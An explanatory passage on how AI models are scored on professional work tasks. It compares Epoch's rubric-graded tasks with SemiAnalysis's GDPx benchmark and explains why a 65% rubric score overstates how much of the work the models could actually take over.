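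The work tasks do not necessarily give a more accurate picture than the index, because Epoch's marking also uses a rubric, which reflects what Epoch wants from a chart or a research plan. The research firm SemiAnalysis has its own benchmark of professional work, GDPx, with 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it reports that the model was poor at software engineering. That result is compatible with Epoch's, because a model can be the best available at professional work and still fall short of what one employer requires.

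A score of 65% on the work tasks does not mean that a model could take over 65% of them, even if the graders judged every item correctly. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easier items, for example by suggesting promising research directions without designing experiments that would work. Epoch had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, so the average leaves out work that the model could already do.
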